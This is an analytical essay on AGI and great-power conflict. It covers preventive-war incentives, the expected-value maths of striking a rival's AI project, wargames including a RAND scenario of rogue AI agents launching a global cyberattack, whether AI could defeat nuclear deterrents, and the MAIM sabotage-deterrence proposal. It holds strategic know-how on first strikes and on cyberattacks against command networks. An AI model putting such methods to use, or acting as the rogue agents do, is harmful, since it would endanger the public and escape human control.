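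According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be quick and the first country's lead to last. They would also have to believe that losing the race would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war. Leaders who believed all of this "might roll the iron dice". Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs, and doubt about any one might stop an attack.

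Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues made a broader case for calm in July 2025, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. RAND lists the six as follows:

- AI makes a country stronger, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Leaders attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger.
- War costs less in lives and money, so leaders are readier to start one.
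- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders pick a fight abroad to distract people.
- Military AI does something that nobody intended.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

The article concludes that none of these is likely to set off a major war directly, because the things that restrained leaders in the past still apply. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons make aggression dangerous, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. The argument works well against the third possibility, for instance, because an army of robots would save soldiers' lives but would not protect the country's cities from nuclear retaliation.

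Fearon's essay supports the same conclusion for a different reason. He argues that even with AGI, no country could safely invade a nuclear power, so a government that fell behind would have less reason to do anything extreme.

These restraints work best against large wars that someone starts deliberately. Mueller agrees that major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be. But leaders may think a small or secret attack would bring them little loss or risk. A government that expected to get away with sabotaging a data centre might have little fear of nuclear weapons, but the victim could work out who was responsible and hit back harder.

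### What leaders believe

Mueller's main point is that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than how fast the technology is actually advancing. Leaders could attack because they mistakenly fear being disarmed, but they would not attack over a real danger they didn't believe in.

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on belief. Suppose a government is deciding whether to strike a rival's AGI project. The strike pays if

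(chance the rival gains dominance) × (loss if it does) × (chance the strike works) > expected cost of the strike.

Suppose a state would suffer a loss of 100 if its rival gained dominance. A strike has a 0.3 chance of preventing this, and its expected harm to the attacker is 10. If leaders think there is a 0.2 chance that the rival will gain dominance, the strike's expected benefit is 0.2 × 100 × 0.3, or 6. That is less than the expected harm, so they do not attack. If they put the chance at 0.6 for the same rival project, the expected benefit is 18 and they attack.

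With these numbers, leaders strike once they think dominance is more than 33 per cent likely. RAND's other variables move that threshold.

| Change to the example | How likely dominance must seem before a strike pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 33% |
| The rival spreads out its data centres, so the chance of success falls to 0.2 | 50% |
| The attacker has AGI of its own, so the chance of success rises to 0.6 | 17% |
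| Leaders expect a dominant rival to be fairly restrained, so the loss is 50 | 67% |
| Retaliation seems more likely, so the expected cost rises to 25 | 83% |

The third row fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that a country with an AGI monopoly is the more likely attacker. Such a country needs less convincing to attack because its attack is more likely to succeed.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that a full nuclear war is as bad as being dominated. If so, both count as a loss of 100 in this calculation, and an expected loss of 10 means a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war. If leaders thought the chance was above 30 per cent, the strike would not be worthwhile even if they were certain that the rival was about to win. Leaders would therefore attack only if they believed both that AGI will be decisive and that the war will stay small.

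Real leaders don't reason this neatly, and they may accept terrible odds if the alternative looks worse. Mueller's example is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation and brought disaster on itself. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AGI race could plausibly feel the same desperation.

Clark notes that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack more likely, although he also says most people would think it crazy not to tell them. Mueller advises the country leading the race not to exaggerate AGI's military value when its rival is insecure. But he admits that the American government has much less influence over how people see AGI than companies do, and that companies have strong incentives to talk it up to attract investment.

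### What exercises have found

Since no government has faced this decision, researchers have asked people to act it out. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise they ran six times. The players advised the American president in meetings led by a simulated National Security Advisor. First they learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

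The players' advice depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed the first country to get it would have an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. These views also affected how seriously players considered options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China, while those who worried most about falling behind wanted America to speed up or to counter China's progress.

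The players had the same intelligence reports but gave different advice because they had different beliefs, as Mueller's argument predicts. The imaginary programme's $200 billion is less than a third of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026. The programme was alarming mostly because of its purpose and deadline. But the players advised only the American side, so we can learn little from the exercise about how China would have responded.

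Another game, Intelligence Rising, does include rivals. Its players typically form four teams that represent governments, including the United States and China, and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from using its AI, and the game's developers have become more worried about this over time. The developers, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, say that the state that is behind "will likely feel justified" in attacking if no treaty guarantees its independence afterwards. Disruptions to the chip supply in the game slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable, which suggests that a state might not win by blockading Taiwan.

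RAND's *Infinite Potential* series also includes an exercise in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council, and one of their most pressing needs was to find out who was responsible. In a real crisis, a government could wrongly blame a rival state for such an attack and start a war.

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran *Red Kraken*, a game about a crisis over Taiwan. Members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party played the United States. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, a large Chinese military exercise had in effect cut off the island, and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on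 US transport. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among five physical targets, such as ports and railways, and five weak points connected with AI, such as stolen passwords and false sensor data. A side won a target by having three more tokens on it than its opponent.

The game had three moves. In the first, the American team spread its defences widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, closing or slowing them for three to five days. In the second, the Americans protected the main transport hubs, and the agent attacked the ports again, along with the software and technology companies that military suppliers use. In the third, the agent attacked AI systems that schedule cargo, corrupting the data people would use to make decisions. Throughout, the agent aimed to delay the American response while leaving Washington unsure whether Beijing was sending a signal or starting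 a war.

That combination could be dangerous, because American leaders might have to decide whether a port failure was the start of an invasion. But the game was designed around cyber operations, so it could not show whether Beijing would choose them over negotiation or a missile attack. CSIS says the game demonstrated how well an agent can imitate Beijing, although there was no real Chinese decision to compare the agent with, and an agent trained on past cyberattacks would naturally favour cyberattacks.

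A War on the Rocks article on wargaming finds that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in the field. The players' backgrounds, the referees and the rules all affect the results. Six runs of Two Moonshots cannot give the probability of war, but they can show which options people consider, what information they ask for and which arguments change their minds. The games are also better at revealing an unforeseen danger than at ruling one out.

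### Do leaders still doubt AGI?

There was more reason for calm in 2025, when it was easier to assume that heads of state were not thinking about superintelligence. CNAS (2026) reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. By the autumn the White House was calling the subject of those talks "superintelligence". In the calculation above, leaders may have moved some way from 0.2 towards 0.6.

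It is hard to say how seriously governments take this danger. They discuss many dangers they don't expect, and Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China suggests that his administration does not take it very seriously. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought policymakers were likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they noted that such complacency reduces the risk of preventive war, so a dramatic demonstration of what AI could do might quickly increase that risk.

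RAND's own work has become less reassuring in some respects. In Root's 2026 model, each country does better by sabotaging the other, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation still less stable. Mueller has also moved from analysing the danger to planning for it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over winning the race, partly by making its AI industry harder to cripple.

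Leaders who take AGI seriously also have more reason to negotiate. The two governments began talks because they had started to worry about the technology, and a leader who expects AGI to be decisive should value a reliable agreement more than a leader who expects another useful product. But a leader who expects AGI to be decisive also has more to lose if the other side cheats.

The part of RAND's argument that relied on doubt is therefore weaker than it was. The part about how destructive a war would be has hardly changed, because both countries can still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. If either came to believe that AGI was about to take away that ability, it would have its strongest reason to attack while it could still threaten to retaliate.

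## Could AGI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

AGI would make nuclear weapons easier to find and attack, but a government that attacked a large, well-hidden arsenal probably still couldn't count on escaping retaliation. The main exception would be a breakthrough so sudden that the other side had no time to respond. A country might also lose confidence in a deterrent that still worked, and the precautions it took could themselves be dangerous.

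The answer largely determines what the winner of the race would gain. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, compare the United States with Russia. The American economy is about 15 times as large, but the United States has little power to force Russia to concede anything Russian leaders would risk nuclear war over. A nuclear state that lost the race to AGI might likewise be much weaker than the winner but too dangerous to conquer.

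A nuclear-armed state without AGI would still lose a lot. Goldstein and Salib expect an AGI superpower to win proxy wars, because nobody can credibly threaten nuclear war over a minor interest. If China got AGI first, for example, the United States might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Losing such contests is a much weaker motive for a preventive attack than the fear of being disarmed.

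People who expect the race to be decisive assume that the loser's deterrent would fail. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes in its model that the first country with AGI dominates the second in every domain and so faces no second strike. According to Goldstein and Salib, Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, argue that the prospect of one country dominating the rest would be an unacceptable threat, according to a summary by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) in *AI and International Security*.

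An attacker could try to destroy the weapons before launch, shoot down any missiles that survived, or cut the weapons off from the people who order their launch. It might also try to get what it wanted through threats alone.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear-armed submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks almost all radar, and engineers design the submarines to be quiet. Winter-Levy notes that submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

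AI might find submarines by combining faint clues. A submarine makes a little noise, disturbs the local magnetic field and sometimes leaves a wake that satellite radar can detect. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that this could work. Pimpale imagines a large fleet of radar satellites. Other satellites would fire pulses of light and could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar network in 2028.

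Navies also replace submarines slowly. Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have reached the level planners expected fifty years after the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines retired, and that submarine would not yet have gone on its first deployment. This thought experiment is not a forecast, but it shows how a weapon could be out of date before it entered service.

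Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could make the oceans transparent. Most underwater drones can't travel for long, and a rival could sabotage sensors in contested waters, jam signals, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon passes on a suggestion to move the submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Fearon also draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) by Edward Geist, who argues that combining so many uncertain readings may be beyond any computer, and that decoys can make the problem harder. Results of this kind usually concern the hardest cases, so AI might do well on easier ones, but an attacker who has to find every submarine can't limit the search to those.

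Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which may be more vulnerable. Satellites collect more images than analysts can study, and AI is good at sorting them. China's parades of its launchers through Beijing have provided material for training such AI. An attacker could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so it would not need an exact location. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres if 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the attack. If AI cuts the delay to five minutes, the area shrinks to about 80 square kilometres.

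The defender can cheaply enlarge the area again. A launcher that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Lalwani adds that a country can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and move the real ones at night or under cloud. Fearon notes that AGI can't predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private, so a launcher crew that picks its route this way leaves no pattern to learn.

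### Shooting down the survivors

Even a shield that only had to stop the missiles left after a first strike would be very hard to build. Defenders have less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

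Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defense. If a nuclear missile now cost $1 million and the interceptor to stop it cost $10 million, a shield against a large arsenal would cost far more than the arsenal itself. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country by automating engineering and paperwork. If that country's interceptors cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, it could afford to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

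His numbers don't quite support this. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold, whereas a tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Pimpale's figures for two American rocket companies show that research and administration make up between half and just over two-thirds of their spending. Eliminating this spending entirely would make their products two or three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and materials, where Pimpale also expects large savings because a device that helps a satellite navigate can cost over $100,000 when its parts cost a few thousand.

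The other side would also try to make interception harder. Decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and a country could stage misleading missile tests to confuse any AI that learned from them. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably. He also suggests that small nuclear devices might be smuggled in rather than delivered by missile, since smugglers already bring in huge quantities of drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

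### How certain would an attacker have to be?

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads, and an attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying each one, whatever happens to the others. On average, three warheads survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the attacker would need a chance of about 0.9998 of destroying each warhead.

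| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average survivors out of 300 | Chance that none of 300 survives | Chance that none of 600 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.3 | 74% | 55% |
| 0.9998 | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |

A shield would improve these odds. In the first row, if it stopped nine out of ten surviving warheads, the chance that none of the 300 got through would rise from 5 to 74 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the shield would have to stop more than 98 per cent of the surviving warheads.

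An attacker could not confirm such figures in advance. To be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was low enough for the last row, it would need about 17,500 realistic trials without a failure, and it could not practise on the enemy's real submarines. Fearon contrasts a first strike with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but which people can test. AGI might produce better simulations, but they would depend on assumptions about the enemy's forces that nobody could check. Lalwani asked Rodriguez, her interviewer, to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. Lalwani doubts that the president would be sure enough to act on it.

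The certainty a leader needs depends on what is at stake. According to the account of nuclear deterrence in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy completely, D is the harm from retaliation and I is the cost of the attack. Let D be 100 and I be 1. If the chance of success is 5 per cent, the prize must be worth more than 1,920, or about 19 times the harm from retaliation. If the chance is 95 per cent, the prize need only be worth a little over 6.

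Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would change little. Most leaders would surely refuse a one-in-twenty chance of losing their cities, regardless of the formula's result. But a leader who expected to be disarmed soon might accept that risk. Humanitarian restraint could also weaken. Pimpale, citing research by Lieber and Press, argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands.

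### When one failure affects every weapon

The 5 per cent figure assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. But many warheads share a submarine, and they all depend on the same leaders. Suppose three submarines carry 100 warheads each, and the attacker has a 0.99 chance of sinking each submarine. On average, three warheads still survive, but the chance that none survives rises to 97 per cent. If any submarine survives, at least 100 warheads do.

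Command networks could be the most serious shared weakness. If a cyberattack had a 50 per cent chance of stopping every launch, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation in the original example would rise from 5 to 52 per cent, even if it had become no better at finding submarines. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken a deterrent, though the hardest to assess. Goldstein and Salib point to another shared weakness in the United States, where only the president can order a launch. Assassinating the president by drone might leave the country unable to respond for a time.

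The attacker's strikes can also all fail for the same reason. One flaw in its targeting software might spare every submarine, or a timely warning might let the defender launch all its missiles before they were hit. If there is a 10 per cent chance that at least one of these happens, the attacker's chance of success is at most 90 per cent, however accurate its weapons are.

Governments protect command networks by duplicating systems and burying bunkers. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Fearon recommends rigorous air gaps, which physically disconnect nuclear systems from other networks. Malware can still cross an air gap, as the Stuxnet virus did when it reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection. But the attacker would have to prepare its malware using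 a model of a secret network, because the enemy might mistake a test on the real network for the start of a war.

A successful cyberattack might disable a nuclear deterrent only temporarily. Fearon expects a disabled network to recover, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Some forces can also retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions for what to do if an attack destroys the country.

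### What the cryptography announcement implies

Recent discoveries in cryptography show that AI can find shared weaknesses that people have missed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws are mathematical, so they had always been there. They don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that three days before the statement, the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to switch to quantum-resistant methods faster.

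If many systems use the same encryption method, a flaw in it makes them all vulnerable at once. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a rival state's laboratory might also find some and keep them secret. Fearon wrote in 2025 that he would be surprised if strong encryption, combined with printed tables of random codes, could not make nuclear communications impenetrable. The companies' discoveries give some reason to trust the encryption less.

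The reported weaknesses do not show that AI can prevent nuclear retaliation. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms, and their statement does not connect the weaknesses to nuclear command. An attacker who could read or even forge an enemy's orders would not necessarily be able to stop real orders from getting through. A table of random codes also has no mathematical pattern to exploit if nobody uses the same code twice.

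The discoveries came early enough for defenders to respond. Both companies now plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. Armed forces may be slower. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that changes to critical strategic systems generally take a very long time, perhaps too long if AI keeps finding new weaknesses.

### Coercion without war

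A country that could disarm its rivals might not need to attack them. Pimpale argues that a credible threat to win almost any war would give a country enormous bargaining power. Goldstein and Salib imagine such a country demanding tribute or annexing territory.

Fearon thinks this would work badly against a state that still had some usable nuclear weapons. If the demand threatened something vital, the state could raise the risk of nuclear war or use a few of its weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make Kim Jong Un stop building nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that the United States lost to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, so technological superiority does not always bring political control.

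Goldstein and Salib suggest that a desperate state could also hide a nuclear stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, causing a nuclear winter. A missile shield would be useless against this. But the state would ruin its own climate too, so others might believe the threat only if the state was facing destruction.

Fearon admits that he has no good answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, but he considers such powers fanciful. He also objects that if people can credit AGI with any ability they imagine, no policy could protect against it. He adds that racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with them.

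### What if AI advances faster than armies can adapt?

Most of the defender's countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the outcome depends on how fast AI produces military advantages and how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantages come faster than states can adapt, their deterrents could be vulnerable for a time.

How much warning rivals had would depend on the kind of breakthrough. Filling the ocean with sensors or putting thousands of interceptors in orbit would take years, and rivals would see it happening. Software that got much more out of existing satellite images might give them no warning. An intelligence explosion could therefore endanger mobile launchers well before it produced a working missile shield. Even so, the attacker's forces would have to test the new methods, rewrite their plans and rehearse thousands of steps without alerting the enemy.

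The two camps disagree mainly about whether AGI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Fearon and Winter-Levy expect each new threat to produce a countermeasure, as happened throughout the Cold War. Even then, the countermeasures left gaps. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, though it could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal. Pimpale thinks a country that was far behind in AI could no longer afford the countermeasures. Fearon and Winter-Levy have the stronger case as long as AI progress takes years, because so many of the countermeasures are cheap, but the Cold War would be a poor guide if that progress took months.

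### A deterrent that its owner doubts

Governments may act before this question is settled. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the mere impression that a rival can find hidden weapons could undermine mutual assured destruction. Fearon thinks better odds of success are unlikely to tempt a leader into a planned first strike. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

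A worried government could build more weapons, but this would help least when the danger was greatest. If an attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying each warhead, doubling the arsenal from 300 to 600 cuts its chance of destroying them all from 5 to 0.2 per cent. If the chance for each warhead is 0.9998, the same doubling cuts the chance of destroying them all only from 95 to 90 per cent. Rivals might also see the extra warheads as preparation for a first strike. New hiding places or ways of delivering weapons would help more.

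The government could also adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, so that its missiles leave their silos before the enemy's warheads arrive. But leaders would have little time to check the warning. Pimpale estimates that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. He also thinks hackers using AI could confuse a warning system or make its owner trust it less, even if they couldn't take control of it.

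If leaders feared that they would be killed or cut off, they might let others launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States could give more people the authority to fire, or that more countries could build dead hands, which launch unless somebody regularly sends a coded signal. Giving more people authority would increase the risk of a rogue launch, and a dead hand might start a nuclear war because of a broken radio.

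Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An automated threat to retaliate is easier to believe because a frightened official cannot call it off, but that also means nobody could stop a launch made in error.

AI is already entering nuclear systems, though not to make launch decisions. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that American early-warning systems are already partly automated, and that AI could improve how they process and check information as the United States modernises its command network. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that the safeguards are not yet in place. The usual promise is to keep a "human in the loop", but Kimball points out that governments have not agreed on what that means.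 A president with five minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation might satisfy some definitions.

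## Can threats of sabotage deter a bid for superintelligence?

A nuclear state that doubted its deterrent could also attack the AI project that was causing the doubt. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to use the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. If every great power expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, perhaps none will make one. The threat might restrain a project that needs a few enormous data centres and takes many months. It would be much weaker against a fast or secret project, which gives governments a reason to work quickly and in secret.

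### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, combines deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive. Hendrycks announced the paper in *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, where he wrote that voluntary industry pauses could not change governments' interest in AI as a route to military dominance.

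The argument starts from the premise that one state's superintelligence would put other states' survival at risk whether or not that state could control it. A state that controlled superintelligence might overwhelm everyone else as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If it lost control, the AI itself might destroy everyone. No great power would wait to see which happened, and promises would not reassure it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to MAIM's critics, that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance that US superintelligence was for peaceful use.

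They worry most about what Hendrycks calls an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. This could set off an intelligence explosion, and human supervision would be weakest when the work was most dangerous.

States would respond in steps, starting with espionage and moving to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2025, MIRI's David Abecassis sees two advantages to escalating gradually. The target gets a chance to back down at each step, and the attacker can find out whether a mild attack is enough before trying a harsher one.

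Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these threats would arise on their own but would be dangerous if left unmanaged. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They also want countries to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a dash to superintelligence. Countries would also develop ways to check on each other, such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable versions depend on such verification.

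### A prediction and a recommendation

The paper predicts that states will behave this way and recommends that they build a regime on that behavior. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that it blurs the two claims. Delaney later separated them in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, where he divides the prediction into three premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

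| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three | 25% |

These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the total is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points gives a total of 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent.

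The second premise requires China to attack, so the 25 per cent is also not the chance that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace. By the same figures, there is a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. Delaney adds that if the United States expected China to attack and expected to back down in response, it might decide not to race, or at least not to race visibly. That would be deterrence in the ordinary sense, but his estimates do not include its probability.

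Whether states should build a MAIM regime depends on what would happen without one and on how people value the outcomes. Delaney considers three outcomes: a war over sabotage that goes nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American dash to superintelligence that China does nothing to stop. Someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who fears nuclear war most, or who does not want China to have a large share in the future, might prefer the American dash. A person could therefore believe the prediction but still reject the recommendation to build a MAIM regime.

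Hendrycks and Khoja answer many objections by appealing to the prediction that states will threaten each other's AI projects with or without MAIM. If so, they argue, the risk of war comes from superintelligence, and MAIM only makes it more manageable. This is a good reply to critics who blame MAIM for tensions that would exist without it. It is less convincing if the prediction has only a one-in-four chance of coming true, because governments that adopted MAIM might then create a threat that would not otherwise exist.

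### Retaliation and prevention

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats are very different. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, so a country may keep thousands of warheads for decades without penalty as long as it does not use them. MAIM threatens an attack on the development of superintelligence, so a country can be a target without having attacked anyone. By the usual definitions this is preventive action, although Hendrycks and Khoja call it "preemption".

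A nuclear threat is also much easier to obey than a MAIM threat. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union only had to refrain from attacking the United States, which it mostly had no wish to do. To obey a MAIM threat, a country would have to give up a project it thought might bring it enormous wealth and power.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that peace then depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM bases order on a standing threat of first strikes. He and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had warned in 2025 that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

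Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but they deny that the difference is a weakness. Nuclear deterrence requires weapons that survive a first strike and a victim who knows whom to punish. MAIM requires neither, since sabotage can stop a project even if nobody finds out who did it. They also reject Rehman and his colleagues' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves.

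Anonymous sabotage could stop a project, but it would be a poor way to send a message. A government that did not know who had attacked it would not know whose demands to meet, and might retaliate against the wrong country. The comparison with Iran is not very encouraging either, because two bombing campaigns left that dispute unsettled even though Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### What would count as crossing the line?

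Deterrence works best when each side knows what it must not do. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence comes in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which a country increases the size of its data centres and training runs a little at a time, and no single step seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin for error. If the process took only days or weeks, a rival could not identify it and respond in time. Drawing the line earlier, when a model becomes able to automate research, would create another problem, because a company that builds a better programming model for its customers is also building a better AI researcher. Even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will do, and they often make a model more capable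 after its main training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence. If a line drawn at the start of fully automated research turned out to be too late, governments could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier one. They also argue that a line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. Nobody knows exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO never would.

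Vague threats can clearly deter, but these are easier cases than AI. A country gives up almost nothing by staying far from blacking out American cities. An AI company that stayed far from automating its research would fall behind its competitors, so companies have a strong reason to get as close to the line as they can. They are already approaching it, as Amodei warned when he proposed a slowdown. If a rival had drawn its line at AI doing half of a company's research, or nine-tenths, the company itself might not have been able to tell when it crossed.

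### Could a rival see it happen?

Even a clear line is useless if nobody can see a rival cross it. Jason Ross Arnold identifies four difficulties in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

- Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials even though they had been following Chinese AI for years.
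- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it and governments can act on it.
- Intelligence services would have to watch many laboratories, some of which spread their work over several sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States.
- Spying can itself make relations worse, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also steal the methods. Each side would have good reason to hide its progress and spread false information about it.

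Mistakes in either direction could be dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was making a bid for superintelligence, when it was really preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or the United States might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until China had already won.

Because real bids would be rare, many of the alarms raised by even a good intelligence service would be false. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is making a bid, and that the service raises the alarm 90 per cent of the time if there is a bid and 10 per cent of the time if there isn't. An alarm would then have only about a 32 per cent chance of being correct. A government could wait for a second, independent warning of the same quality, which would raise that chance to 81 per cent. But waiting would take time and increase the share of real bids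 it missed from 10 to 19 per cent, so a government that thought a missed bid would be fatal might act on the first warning.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence more dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. They hope the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections, which would reduce mistakes. MIRI finds this circular, because states would not know when to carry out the threat without the inspections it was meant to secure. A government could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to identify, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. But that would be closer to blackmail than to deterrence, and Abecassis thinks the target would have good reason to resist.

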